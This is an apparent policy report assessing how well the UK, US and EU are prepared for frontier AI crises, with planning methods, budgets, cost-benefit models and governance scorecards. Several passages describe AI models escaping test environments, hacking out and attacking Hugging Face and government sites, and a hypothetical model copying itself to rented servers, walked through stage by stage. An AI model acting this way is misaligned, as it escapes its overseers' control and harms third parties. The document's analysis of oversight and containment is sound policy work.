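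HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October, alongside £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits save public money, but they make the laboratory dependent on companies that the government may one day need to restrain.

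### Planning for functions instead of forecasts

Budgets show how much capacity a government has, but not whether it is the right kind. Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and damage, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that this method fails for AI. Expert forecasts of when powerful systems will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and models can gain abilities abruptly. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years, which excludes many of the AI scenarios that worry people most.

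Capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used, starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis. Officials don't need to know whether a model will escape in 2027 or 2035 to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and which law would let it act. The paper turns this into a procedure:

1. Planners write scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each kind they choose three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three features give 2³ = 8 combinations, and planners look for a severe scenario to fit each one.
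2. They list capabilities, each of which pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The paper has 65.
3. They rate every capability in every scenario. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also score, from 1 to 3, how much it helps and how much harm it does to others.
4. They choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is relevant, scores at least 2 for helping and scores no more than 2 for harm. Its priority is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

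The fixed combinations in the first step stop planners from filling the list with a single type of threat. An earlier American list of capabilities was based on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so their findings are illustrative. They judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what a response needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

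Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the paper warns that a government with only some of them may effectively have none. Simple arithmetic shows why. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all would work is:

0.9^12 ≈ 28%

In practice, failures often share a cause, and a partial response might still limit the damage. The 28% figure therefore only illustrates how quickly small weaknesses add up.

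Coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios. But under a stricter rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis, mobilising institutions met this standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. Governments therefore need a way to shut down AI systems as well as the ability to convene the right people quickly.

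The ratings assume a generically competent government. Finding out whether a real one has these capabilities takes a separate check, country by country.

### A model copies itself to rented servers

Mengesha and colleagues mention the case of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. Part of this scenario has a precedent in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the full scenario happened at an American company, an assessor could check what the US government was able to do at each step.

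1. Detection. The developer or the cloud company would probably notice first, from strange network traffic or an account nobody recognises. The government has no monitoring of its own inside the developer. Europe has the same weakness. After the July break-in Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai.
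2. Notification. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports drops to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report goes to the state's emergency services office, which would then have to alert Washington. A model could copy itself many times in an afternoon.
3. Assessment. Someone must work out what the model can do and where it has gone. CAISSI has some of the expertise, though its small staff would depend heavily on the developer. When Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations in April, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks later, according to IFP.
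4. Command. The Commerce Department, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the White House could all claim the case. Trump has named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out. After the Mythos release, the White House had to set up a task force in a hurry.
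5. Containment. The FBI can get a warrant to remove malicious software from other people's computers. It did so in 2021, when it removed hackers' tools from hundreds of email servers, and American cloud companies would probably cooperate. The restrictions of June 2026 would be less use. They worked because Anthropic obeyed them, but a company cannot take a copy offline if it no longer controls it. If the copy has reached servers abroad, Washington needs another government's help.
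6. Confirmation. Officials would want proof that no copy had survived. Nobody has a reliable way to provide it.

The United States is best equipped for containment on its own territory, where ordinary police powers apply, but it might learn of the escape too late to use them. Better detection would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the companies, which would probably take a new law. To reduce confusion over command, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost almost nothing.

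### Capacity as a choice

The main objection to judging governments by what they are able to do is that they decide what resources to give themselves. A driver with failed brakes cannot stop at a red light, but she is still to blame if she knew about the fault and put off the repair. Similarly, a government that declines to hire inspectors cannot use the lack of inspectors as an excuse.

The American figures support the objection. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to do everything the administration's own AI Action Plan requires of it. A minimal version would cost $26 million. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on the centre as Britain spends on its counterpart, the centre would get $850 million.

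Money for CAISI could also come from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which received $1.85 billion last year, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's leaders have considerable freedom over about 70% of its main research account, according to IFP. Congress could charge developers fees as well. The FDA collects nearly half its budget in fees from the industries it regulates, and drug reviews became much faster after Congress introduced the first of these fees in 1992.

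Officials know about the shortage. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June. But the same request would cut funding for NIST as a whole from $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added.

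More money would not fix all of the centre's problems. The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. The administration instead plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that politics will influence the test results, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and funding.

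The objection is strong, but capacity takes time to build. A government that first took the danger seriously last month cannot have a trained inspectorate today, whatever it spends. It is fair to judge a government by what it could have built since it first had good reason to start. For Britain and the United States, that was no later than November 2023, when both announced their AI safety institutes. Britain has since recruited senior people from the leading AI companies, so low government pay is not a sufficient excuse for lacking capacity, though a poor country with no AI industry has a much better excuse.

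### Lack of means and lack of will

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what would change if the government had twice the money and staff.

In safety science, governments lack some of the means they need. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in late November the British institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Doubling the institute's budget would speed up the research but would not immediately produce that proof. Critics therefore cannot fairly blame Britain for failing to certify such systems as safe, though they can ask whether it should let companies deploy them.

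The White House has kept the American review framework unpublished since August for lack of will, since publishing it would require no new staff, money or law. Officials may have good reasons to withhold the details of a classified hacking test, but those reasons hardly apply to the whole document.

Many shortfalls come partly from a lack of means and partly from a lack of will. Europe's shortage of inspectors looks like a lack of means to the people in the unit, but the Commission employs about 32,000 people, and 160 people would be half of one per cent of its staff. National governments in the EU had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for supervising the AI market, and by the following March only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so. Designating an office takes little money, so low priority is the more likely explanation. In Britain, the institute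 has the skill to examine models but no right to demand them. Parliament could grant that right, but *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government is struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

### Due diligence in international law

The duty of due diligence in international law takes a state's means into account without letting governments use them as an excuse. It requires a state to make a serious effort to stop activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. A state that did everything it reasonably could has met the duty even if the harm occurs, but a careless state can breach it.

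The International Court of Justice explained the standard at length in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. States must use "all the means at their disposal" to prevent significant harm to the climate, and how much this requires depends on several things:

- The graver the possible harm, the more a state must do. The court called the standard for climate change stringent.
- As scientific knowledge improves, a state must do more. Uncertainty is not a reason to wait where the harm could be serious or irreversible.
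- Rich and technically advanced states must do more than poor ones, but every state must do what it can.

The court also said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. This would matter for AI because private companies build nearly all frontier models.

Legal scholars have begun to apply due diligence to AI, though mostly in neighbouring fields. Bérénice Boutin argued in 2023 that a state can be responsible if, while developing or buying a military AI system, it fails to make sure that the system complies with international law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of experts published in 2017, applies due diligence to cyber operations. Its rule would cover an AI agent that attacked foreign networks from American servers if the American government knew or should have known of the attack. But most of the experts thought that a state need not take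 preventive measures against attacks it does not yet know of. Britain went further in 2021 and said there was not enough state practice to establish a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace.

No international court has applied the due diligence standard to frontier AI. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the climate opinion drew on decades of environmental treaties and an agreed body of science that AI lacks. But the standard works well as a way of judging governments even without a court. It requires the most from the United States, which has the most money and expertise and is home to most of the leading developers. A country with no frontier developers has to do little beyond cooperating when a model reaches its servers.

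### The verdict

The American response is inadequate for a country with its resources. The United States has an economy about eight times the size of Britain's but spends an eighth as much on its testing centre, and it has given the centre no power over developers. Britain does well on money and skill but has also left its institute without legal powers. The European Union has legal powers but too few staff to use them often.

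An optimist can fairly excuse all three governments for not knowing how to prove that a much more capable system is safe, and can point to new funding in Britain and a larger budget request in Washington. Their failure to take cheap measures is harder to excuse. The United States could name a lead agency for responding to an escaped model, appoint a permanent director of its testing centre and publish its review framework without a scientific discovery or a larger budget.

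## Measuring the response against the evidence of harm and the cost of overreacting

Most of the failings described so far are failures to do enough. Some people think governments can also fail by doing too much, or by acting before anyone understands the problem. In their view, a good rule addresses a demonstrated harm and prevents more harm than it causes. They may still worry about AI, and they disagree about what governments should do instead of regulating early.

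### Waiting until the problem takes shape

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, argues for waiting because legislators do not yet know what they would be regulating. For example, an AI that learns by keeping a growing record of its work would need quite different oversight from one that keeps changing its own internal settings. Yet in September 2025 Ball told the interviewer Wiblin that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, and he called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat.

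Early rules are hard to undo because companies and agencies organise themselves around them. Ball worries that strict rules could severely hamper freely available models, which he thinks might be the best check on a few very powerful companies. He admits he may be wrong about those models, and sees that uncertainty as a reason not to legislate. 80,000 Hours quotes his fear that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the world the rules were supposed to prevent.

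Ball applied this to two California bills. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to stay able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based" analysis of frontier models, according to a California Senate press release. In 2025 Ball supported SB 53. By then he was impressed by the new capabilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. SB 53 also relied on transparency and whistleblower protection, which he thinks help in almost any future.

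Ball makes exceptions for well-understood threats with a technical remedy, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If suppliers check every order above 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), a customer can order pieces of 49 and stitch them together. Ball accepts this weakness because outbreak monitoring and fast vaccine production can counter some of the threats that screening misses. He says that trying to guarantee that nobody could ever misuse a model would require "massive government intrusion into private life".

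For the companies themselves, Ball prefers a system like bank supervision to one like drug approval. Private bodies would examine a developer's practices under government oversight. In a Carnegie paper, Ball (2025) and a co-author argued for regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball would identify these developers by their research spending, which companies already track carefully because it is tax-deductible. Legislators have moved some way towards his position. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers above a certain revenue, and two of the three federal bills would have independent verification organisations do the testing.

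Ball now has a commercial interest in the question. In June 2026 he announced on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would build a frontier policy team at OpenAI. The arguments above predate that job.

### The copyright law of 1998

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act is a good example of the lock-in that Ball fears. The US Congress passed it in 1998, when the internet was still new to most people, with strong support from both parties. To discourage piracy, the Act banned breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. The ban can apply even when someone breaks a lock for a use that infringes no copyright.

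The ban soon affected people who were not pirates. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in a music-protection scheme after the record industry threatened legal action, though they presented it later that year. Critics say the law discouraged research on encryption and so made software less secure, while doing little to stop copying. Congress had included exceptions for security testing and encryption research, but they were narrow. The Library of Congress, which reviews temporary exemptions every three years, did not approve a broader one for good-faith security work until 2015, and the ban itself is still in force.

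An AI law that punished anyone who bypassed a model's safeguards could deter outside testers in the same way. But the 1998 law's problems came as much from its drafting as from its timing. Congress could have avoided most of them that year by banning only the breaking of digital locks in order to infringe copyright.

### Lost innovation as a harm

Free-market groups treat a rule's burden on innovation as a harm in its own right. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, a submission to the White House for a taxpayers' group, Nabil (2025) suggests giving regulators a statutory duty to consider innovation, so that they would have to weigh the risk of slowing AI down as well as the risks of AI itself. Nabil wants them to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology, and complains that the European Union puts too many different uses in one class, so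 that an online English test much cheaper than the established exams would have to meet the same standards as AI for medical diagnosis.

The administration's Action Plan of July 2025 took a similar position, describing red tape as an obstacle to American leadership and telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. Koonin, in a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, calls the administration's approach "a coherent if contested philosophy" but says the administration has not escaped its own interventionist impulses. Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of Executive Order 14409 because he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. He then signed a milder version, and within two weeks his officials had forced Anthropic's newest models offline.

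In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball called the result a de facto licensing regime. Willison (2026) quotes his argument that a developer earns its best margins in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay hurts, and that nobody will build $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), worried about how officials would treat "politically unfavored actors".

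These groups also think legislation can go too far. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill's measures as among the most radical ever proposed in an American bill.

A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose that AI adds one percentage point a year to American growth, and that a safety review holds up every new model by a month. Output would then always run a month behind where it could have been:

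1% × 1/12 × $31 trillion ≈ $26 billion a year

If the review removed a tenth of the extinction risk, it would be worth $5.4 billion a year to someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, and $170 billion a year to someone who expects a 1% risk over the next twenty years. The second person should support the review, and the first should oppose it unless it also prevents enough ordinary harm, such as hacking, to justify its cost. Both could support a law that only requires companies to publish their safety plans, because it would cost so little.

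Nabil warns Republicans against assuming that every AI rule is bad and that having no rules is progress, because a country without a coherent framework could end up with more misuse and a patchwork of state laws.

### Resilience and reform

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that AI will keep improving quickly but that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to transform society by itself and with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so governments cannot rely only on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

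They want more resilience, the ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is resilient, and so is a power company that repairs software flaws before hackers find them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method for judging how vulnerable and how resilient a country is. It argues for looking beyond the models because tests before release predict risk poorly, since much depends on how people use a model and on what scale.

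Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform institutions as well as defend them. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will become the bottleneck, and they would ask whether regulators could make testing faster. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of how protecting the status quo can block progress. A rule that blocks such cars can do harm even though it prevents some accidents.

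This version of the standard can be stricter on governments than a checklist of AI laws. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it from the risks. Noema's essay *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* finds concrete plans for building and aligning AI but little discussion of preparing society for it. Britain does better, since its October funding included £295 million for biological and cyber defence.

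Resilience helps society recover from harms that leave survivors, whoever or whatever causes them. It offers little protection against a system that could overcome every defence, so people who expect such a system will want governments to prevent it from being built.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

If AI makes people much richer and healthier, delaying it will also lead to deaths that it could have prevented. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for those benefits. His later work addresses a different question, how much to spend on reducing the risk.

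Whether a gamble for more wealth is worth taking depends on how much good the extra wealth would do. Economists use "utility" to mean the good a person gets from consumption. An extra thousand dollars usually adds less utility to a rich life than to a poor one. The faster this gain shrinks as wealth grows, the less sense it makes to gamble a comfortable life for a richer one. Economists call this reluctance to gamble "risk aversion."

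With logarithmic utility, which has the lowest risk aversion that Jones considers in detail, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, death counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6. At a risk aversion of 2, the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

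In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. The left-hand side starts at about 6, since Jones values a year of American life at $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the two sides meet, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is:

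1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

With a risk aversion of 2, the two sides become equal after only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5, already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all.

Jones's fuller model has a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
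|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a 2025 summary, Jones puts the limit for the two more cautious groups at "2% or less", which fits a risk aversion of 3 but is too low for a risk aversion of 2.

Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on utility does not limit their value. People in the model have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1%, or 2% in all. Halving the death rate cuts the total to 1.5%, which makes the expected future a third more valuable. For that gain alone, they should accept a risk of up to 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2 = 25%. Extra income accounts for the rest.

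These results can support nearly any policy. The 5% median from one survey of AI researchers is just above the limit for a risk aversion of 2, but far below it if AI also halves the death rate. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model to 200 years, which is a lot to assume. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and says the aim is to show what the answer depends on.

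The model also leaves out the most important option for regulation, which is to delay AI while making it safer. If AI would halve a 1% death rate, each year of delay exposes everyone to an extra 0.5% chance of dying. Leaving income aside, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, for example from 5% to below 4.5%. The actual threshold is lower because most people who die in a given year are old and have fewer years to lose.

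In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones points out that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. That is a reason for governments to have a say, even for someone who mainly fears overregulation.

### What counts as evidence in 2026

AI models have now escaped their developer's control, which opponents of SB 1047 could still call hypothetical in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on how well they could exploit vulnerable software got out of the test by hacking the systems around it, and attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage.

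*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes other cases, attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, which it attributes to badly designed experiments at AI companies. It also cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. None of the models involved had been released, so the rules Nabil prefers, which cover how customers use AI, would not have prevented these attacks, and neither would a test just before release.

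In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family is suing the company over a teenager's suicide. Ball thinks that liability suits are a good way to deal with harms nobody predicted, and that some of the technical fixes for cases like this one would also make it harder to misuse AI for bioweapons.

The escapes show that a model under test can get out and attack third parties, which is the evidence a legislator needs for a rule on secure testing. They are much weaker evidence for a ban on superintelligence, and none of this shows that AI will cause a catastrophe.

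Waiting for evidence also works only if the evidence reaches officials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents EU law requires companies to report. People who favor waiting for evidence should therefore support closing this reporting gap first.

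### When the first proof comes too late

A government that waits for clear proof of an irreversible harm may get it only when the harm occurs. Waiting therefore depends on smaller accidents coming first and resembling the large one closely enough to serve as a warning. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some dangers will give such warnings, but a pandemic engineered with the help of AI might not. Ball accepts part of this argument, since he thinks governments are better placed than markets to deal with unlikely catastrophes.

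One option, which Bengio and colleagues also recommended, is to agree on a rule now that takes effect when a specified condition is met. For instance, legislators could decide that once a model can break into a well-defended network in a test, its developer must keep it on isolated computers until outside experts have checked the safeguards.

Writing a good trigger is difficult. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new rules, considers a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of building better AI. He asks whether the pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build the next ones, but asks who would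 set the criteria.

Timing matters too. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take to start:

2^(18 ÷ 4) ≈ 23

If governments start an 18-month process like this only after the trigger is reached, they need to set the trigger at about one twenty-third of the level they consider dangerous. They can set it much closer to that level if the law is in force and inspectors are already working. Because tests can miss an ability, an incident such as an escape should also trigger the rule.

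Triggers would also protect companies. In June 2026, the government had published no threshold from which Anthropic and OpenAI could learn when it would restrict a model or what they could do to get it released. The administration had rejected mandatory licensing, but it imposed the kind of unpredictable burden that opponents of regulation warn about, partly because it had no rule ready.

### The verdict

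By this standard, the government response was broadly adequate until spring 2026. California's law on frontier AI imposed a small enough burden for a regulation sceptic like Ball to support it, and the European Union's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems looks like a sensible correction. Critics such as Nabil would still say that Europe regulates too many low-risk uses.

The American response has since gone too far in some ways and not far enough in others. The June restrictions were costly and arbitrary, even if the fear of what Mythos could do was reasonable. There is still no federal law on how companies must contain a model during testing, although models have escaped from tests and attacked outsiders. A narrow law on containment and incident reporting would address this demonstrated harm at a modest cost. People who still want to wait should say what further evidence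 they need.

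## Whether scores for laws and institutions show that a government is prepared

Optimists about the government response can point to many rules and offices. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an attempt by researchers at Georgetown University and MIT to sort more than 950 AI governance documents by topics such as the risks they cover. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the sorting, after comparing several AI models with human reviewers on six of the documents. Pessimists ask what these documents have changed inside AI companies.

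Inspectors need a law that lets them into a company and an office that pays them, and both have to exist years before anyone can see results. Optimists therefore argue for judging governments early by scoring their laws and institutions. This is sensible if countries with good laws and institutions usually handle crises better than others. That should be tested, because otherwise the scores mostly measure how well governments write documents.

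### Three scorecards from 2026

The fullest results are in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. It assesses the governance readiness of 24 countries, meaning how well prepared they are on paper. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and grouped the answers into 22 indicators under six dimensions. Each country received a tier on each indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements".

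| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Incident response and recovery | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing of models and systems | Less than 40% |
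| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

Institutions were the strongest of the six dimensions. Testing, verification and accountability were weaker, and rich countries did better overall than poorer ones.

Prabhakar and colleagues published a scoring method in August, but no full set of scores. An assessor collects a country's official AI laws, strategies, guidance and budgets as they stood on a chosen date, then scores them on dozens of questions grouped under 25 criteria in five categories. Scores run from 1 for no provision to 5 for a comprehensive one, and the assessor cites the text behind each score. The paper gives scores only for legal force, with 5 for the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI statute and 2 for Singapore's voluntary framework.

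*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores documents instead of countries. It rates 21 laws, declarations and company policies on each of 29 risks. A document gets 0 if it ignores a risk, 1 if it mentions it, 2 if it has provisions to reduce it and 3 if it also has a means of enforcing them. The 609 scores average 0.64. Only 2% are 3s, nearly all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. When the risks are grouped into eight categories, 58% of the combinations of document and category score 0.

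Franklin finds that company policies cover the most serious dangers better than the law does. The voluntary policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind score 2.3 on keeping AI systems under control, while the EU AI Act scores 1.3. The same policies barely cover lost jobs or a few companies dominating the market. Franklin attributes this to companies writing about the risks whose solutions let them keep selling AI and leaving out the ones they contribute to.

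### Who made them

The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator. Most of its writing group came from Chinese research bodies, and one of the three co-leads was Zeng Yi, the researcher who spoke at Bernie Sanders's event. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which any Chinese rules would have to govern. The contributors also included experts from Cambridge and the British Standards Institution.

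The report doesn't rank countries, so any bias in China's favor is more likely to come from the choice of questions. A country can reach the top tier for laws only if it has rules on AI-generated content, which the Chinese government has made a priority. None of the 130 questions is about whether a regulator is independent of the government, a question that Prabhakar and colleagues include.

Prabhakar and colleagues work at universities in India and the United States and have no obvious stake in the result. But nobody has yet used their method on a whole country, so nobody knows whether two assessors would give similar marks. Franklin worked alone and posted the matrix on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers tend to take AI risk seriously. Franklin also published the passages behind the scores, so anyone can check them.

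### Easy questions and hard ones

The World Internet Conference's results show strong institutions and weak controls, as a pessimist would expect. Some of this gap comes from the questions, because some indicators are more demanding than others.

To reach tier A for standards, a country needs a national AI standard, which can be an exact copy of an international one. It must also take part in the international committee on AI standards and do one more thing, such as publish a plan for future work. A competent ministry could do all this without contacting an AI company. For controls on deployment, tier A requires officials to have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since January 2024. Unsurprisingly, two-thirds of countries reached tier A for standards and a fifth reached it for controls on deployment.

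The figure for independent verification is probably too high for the same reason. A country can reach tier A with a voluntary certification scheme and a rule that someone must supervise AI systems after release, even if no outsider has examined a frontier model there.

The harder questions are more useful because they concern what officials have done, but they can still mislead. A country where no AI system has needed suspending cannot reach tier A for deployment controls, however good its regulator is. The restrictions the US government placed on Anthropic's models in June would count in its favour, although it had published no rule for imposing them.

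### The EU AI Act on all three

The same law does very differently on each scorecard.

| Scorecard | What the scorecard asks | Result for the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | Does the country have AI laws, and have officials used them? | Enough for tier B on laws |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | How binding is the law? | 5 out of 5 for legal force |
| Franklin | Does the text address each risk and provide for enforcement? | 1.3 out of 3 on alignment and control, 0.5 on security and conflict |

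The World Internet Conference rates 24 countries rather than the EU AI Act itself, and it counts the Act as law in the three that are EU members, France, Germany and Italy. A country reaches tier B if it has a binding AI law, and tier A if its officials have also investigated an AI product or made a decision about one.

Italy meets that condition because its privacy regulator blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and the researchers count decisions by privacy regulators. Italy's better-known 2023 order against ChatGPT does not count, because the researchers include official actions only from 2024. So two countries under the same AI Act can end up in different tiers.

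Prabhakar and colleagues score legal force only on the Act's status. The Act gets full marks because it is binding legislation with penalties, and it would have got them on the day it entered into force. They point out that this mark does not reflect whether the Act is well designed or enforced.

Franklin's score for the Act is low because the question is so broad. The Act covers some ways people could lose control of AI but barely addresses conflict between states, so zeros pull down its average. Franklin scored the Act in April, but the August start of the Commission's power to fine would not change the score, because the penalties were already in the text.

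None of the three methods measures whether companies comply with the duty to report serious incidents. The Act contains that duty, which is enough for tier B on incident reporting under one method. For tier A, a country also needs an official channel and a published record of officials handling a particular AI incident. The other two methods require only the provision. Europe would not lose a point under any of the three because OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident in May.

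### What an average hides

Prabhakar and colleagues combine their marks into an overall score by giving each of the five categories 20% of the total. They divide that equally among the criteria in the category, and then among the questions under each criterion. The weight of a single question therefore depends on how many neighbours it has:

- Incident reporting: 20% × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1%
- Ways for people to override or shut down an AI system: 20% × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1%
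- Public education about AI: 20% × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1.33%
- A detailed implementation plan: 20% × 1/6 × 1 = 3.33%

The question about an implementation plan carries more than three times the weight of the one about a way to shut a system down because it is the only question under its criterion, not because anyone decided it matters that much more.

Suppose a government with excellent rules on shutting down AI systems repeals them all, and its mark for those rules falls from 5 to 1. Its overall score drops by 4 × 1%, or 0.04 points. If it also starts a good public education programme where it had none, its mark for public education rises from 1 to 4 and adds 3 × 1.33%, also 0.04 points, so the overall score stays the same.

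Whole categories can offset each other too. A country with no safety provisions at all but full marks in the other four categories would score:

20% × 1 + 80% × 5 = 4.2

A country with clear provisions in every category, including safety, would get 4.0 and rank below it.

Prabhakar and colleagues recognize this problem. They call equal weighting a transparent starting point, tell readers to look at the category results first, and let assessors choose other weights if they declare them before scoring. These precautions help with gaps between categories but not with gaps within a category. A minimum requirement would work better for the gravest risks. For example, a country with no way of stopping a dangerous system could not score above 2 overall. The World Internet Conference applies a similar rule within each indicator, where a country must meet every condition for a tier to be placed in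 it.

Franklin's average has a different fault. Imagine that every one of the 29 risks had one excellent, enforceable law, and that the other 20 documents ignored it. Each risk would then have a single 3 and twenty 0s:

3 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.14

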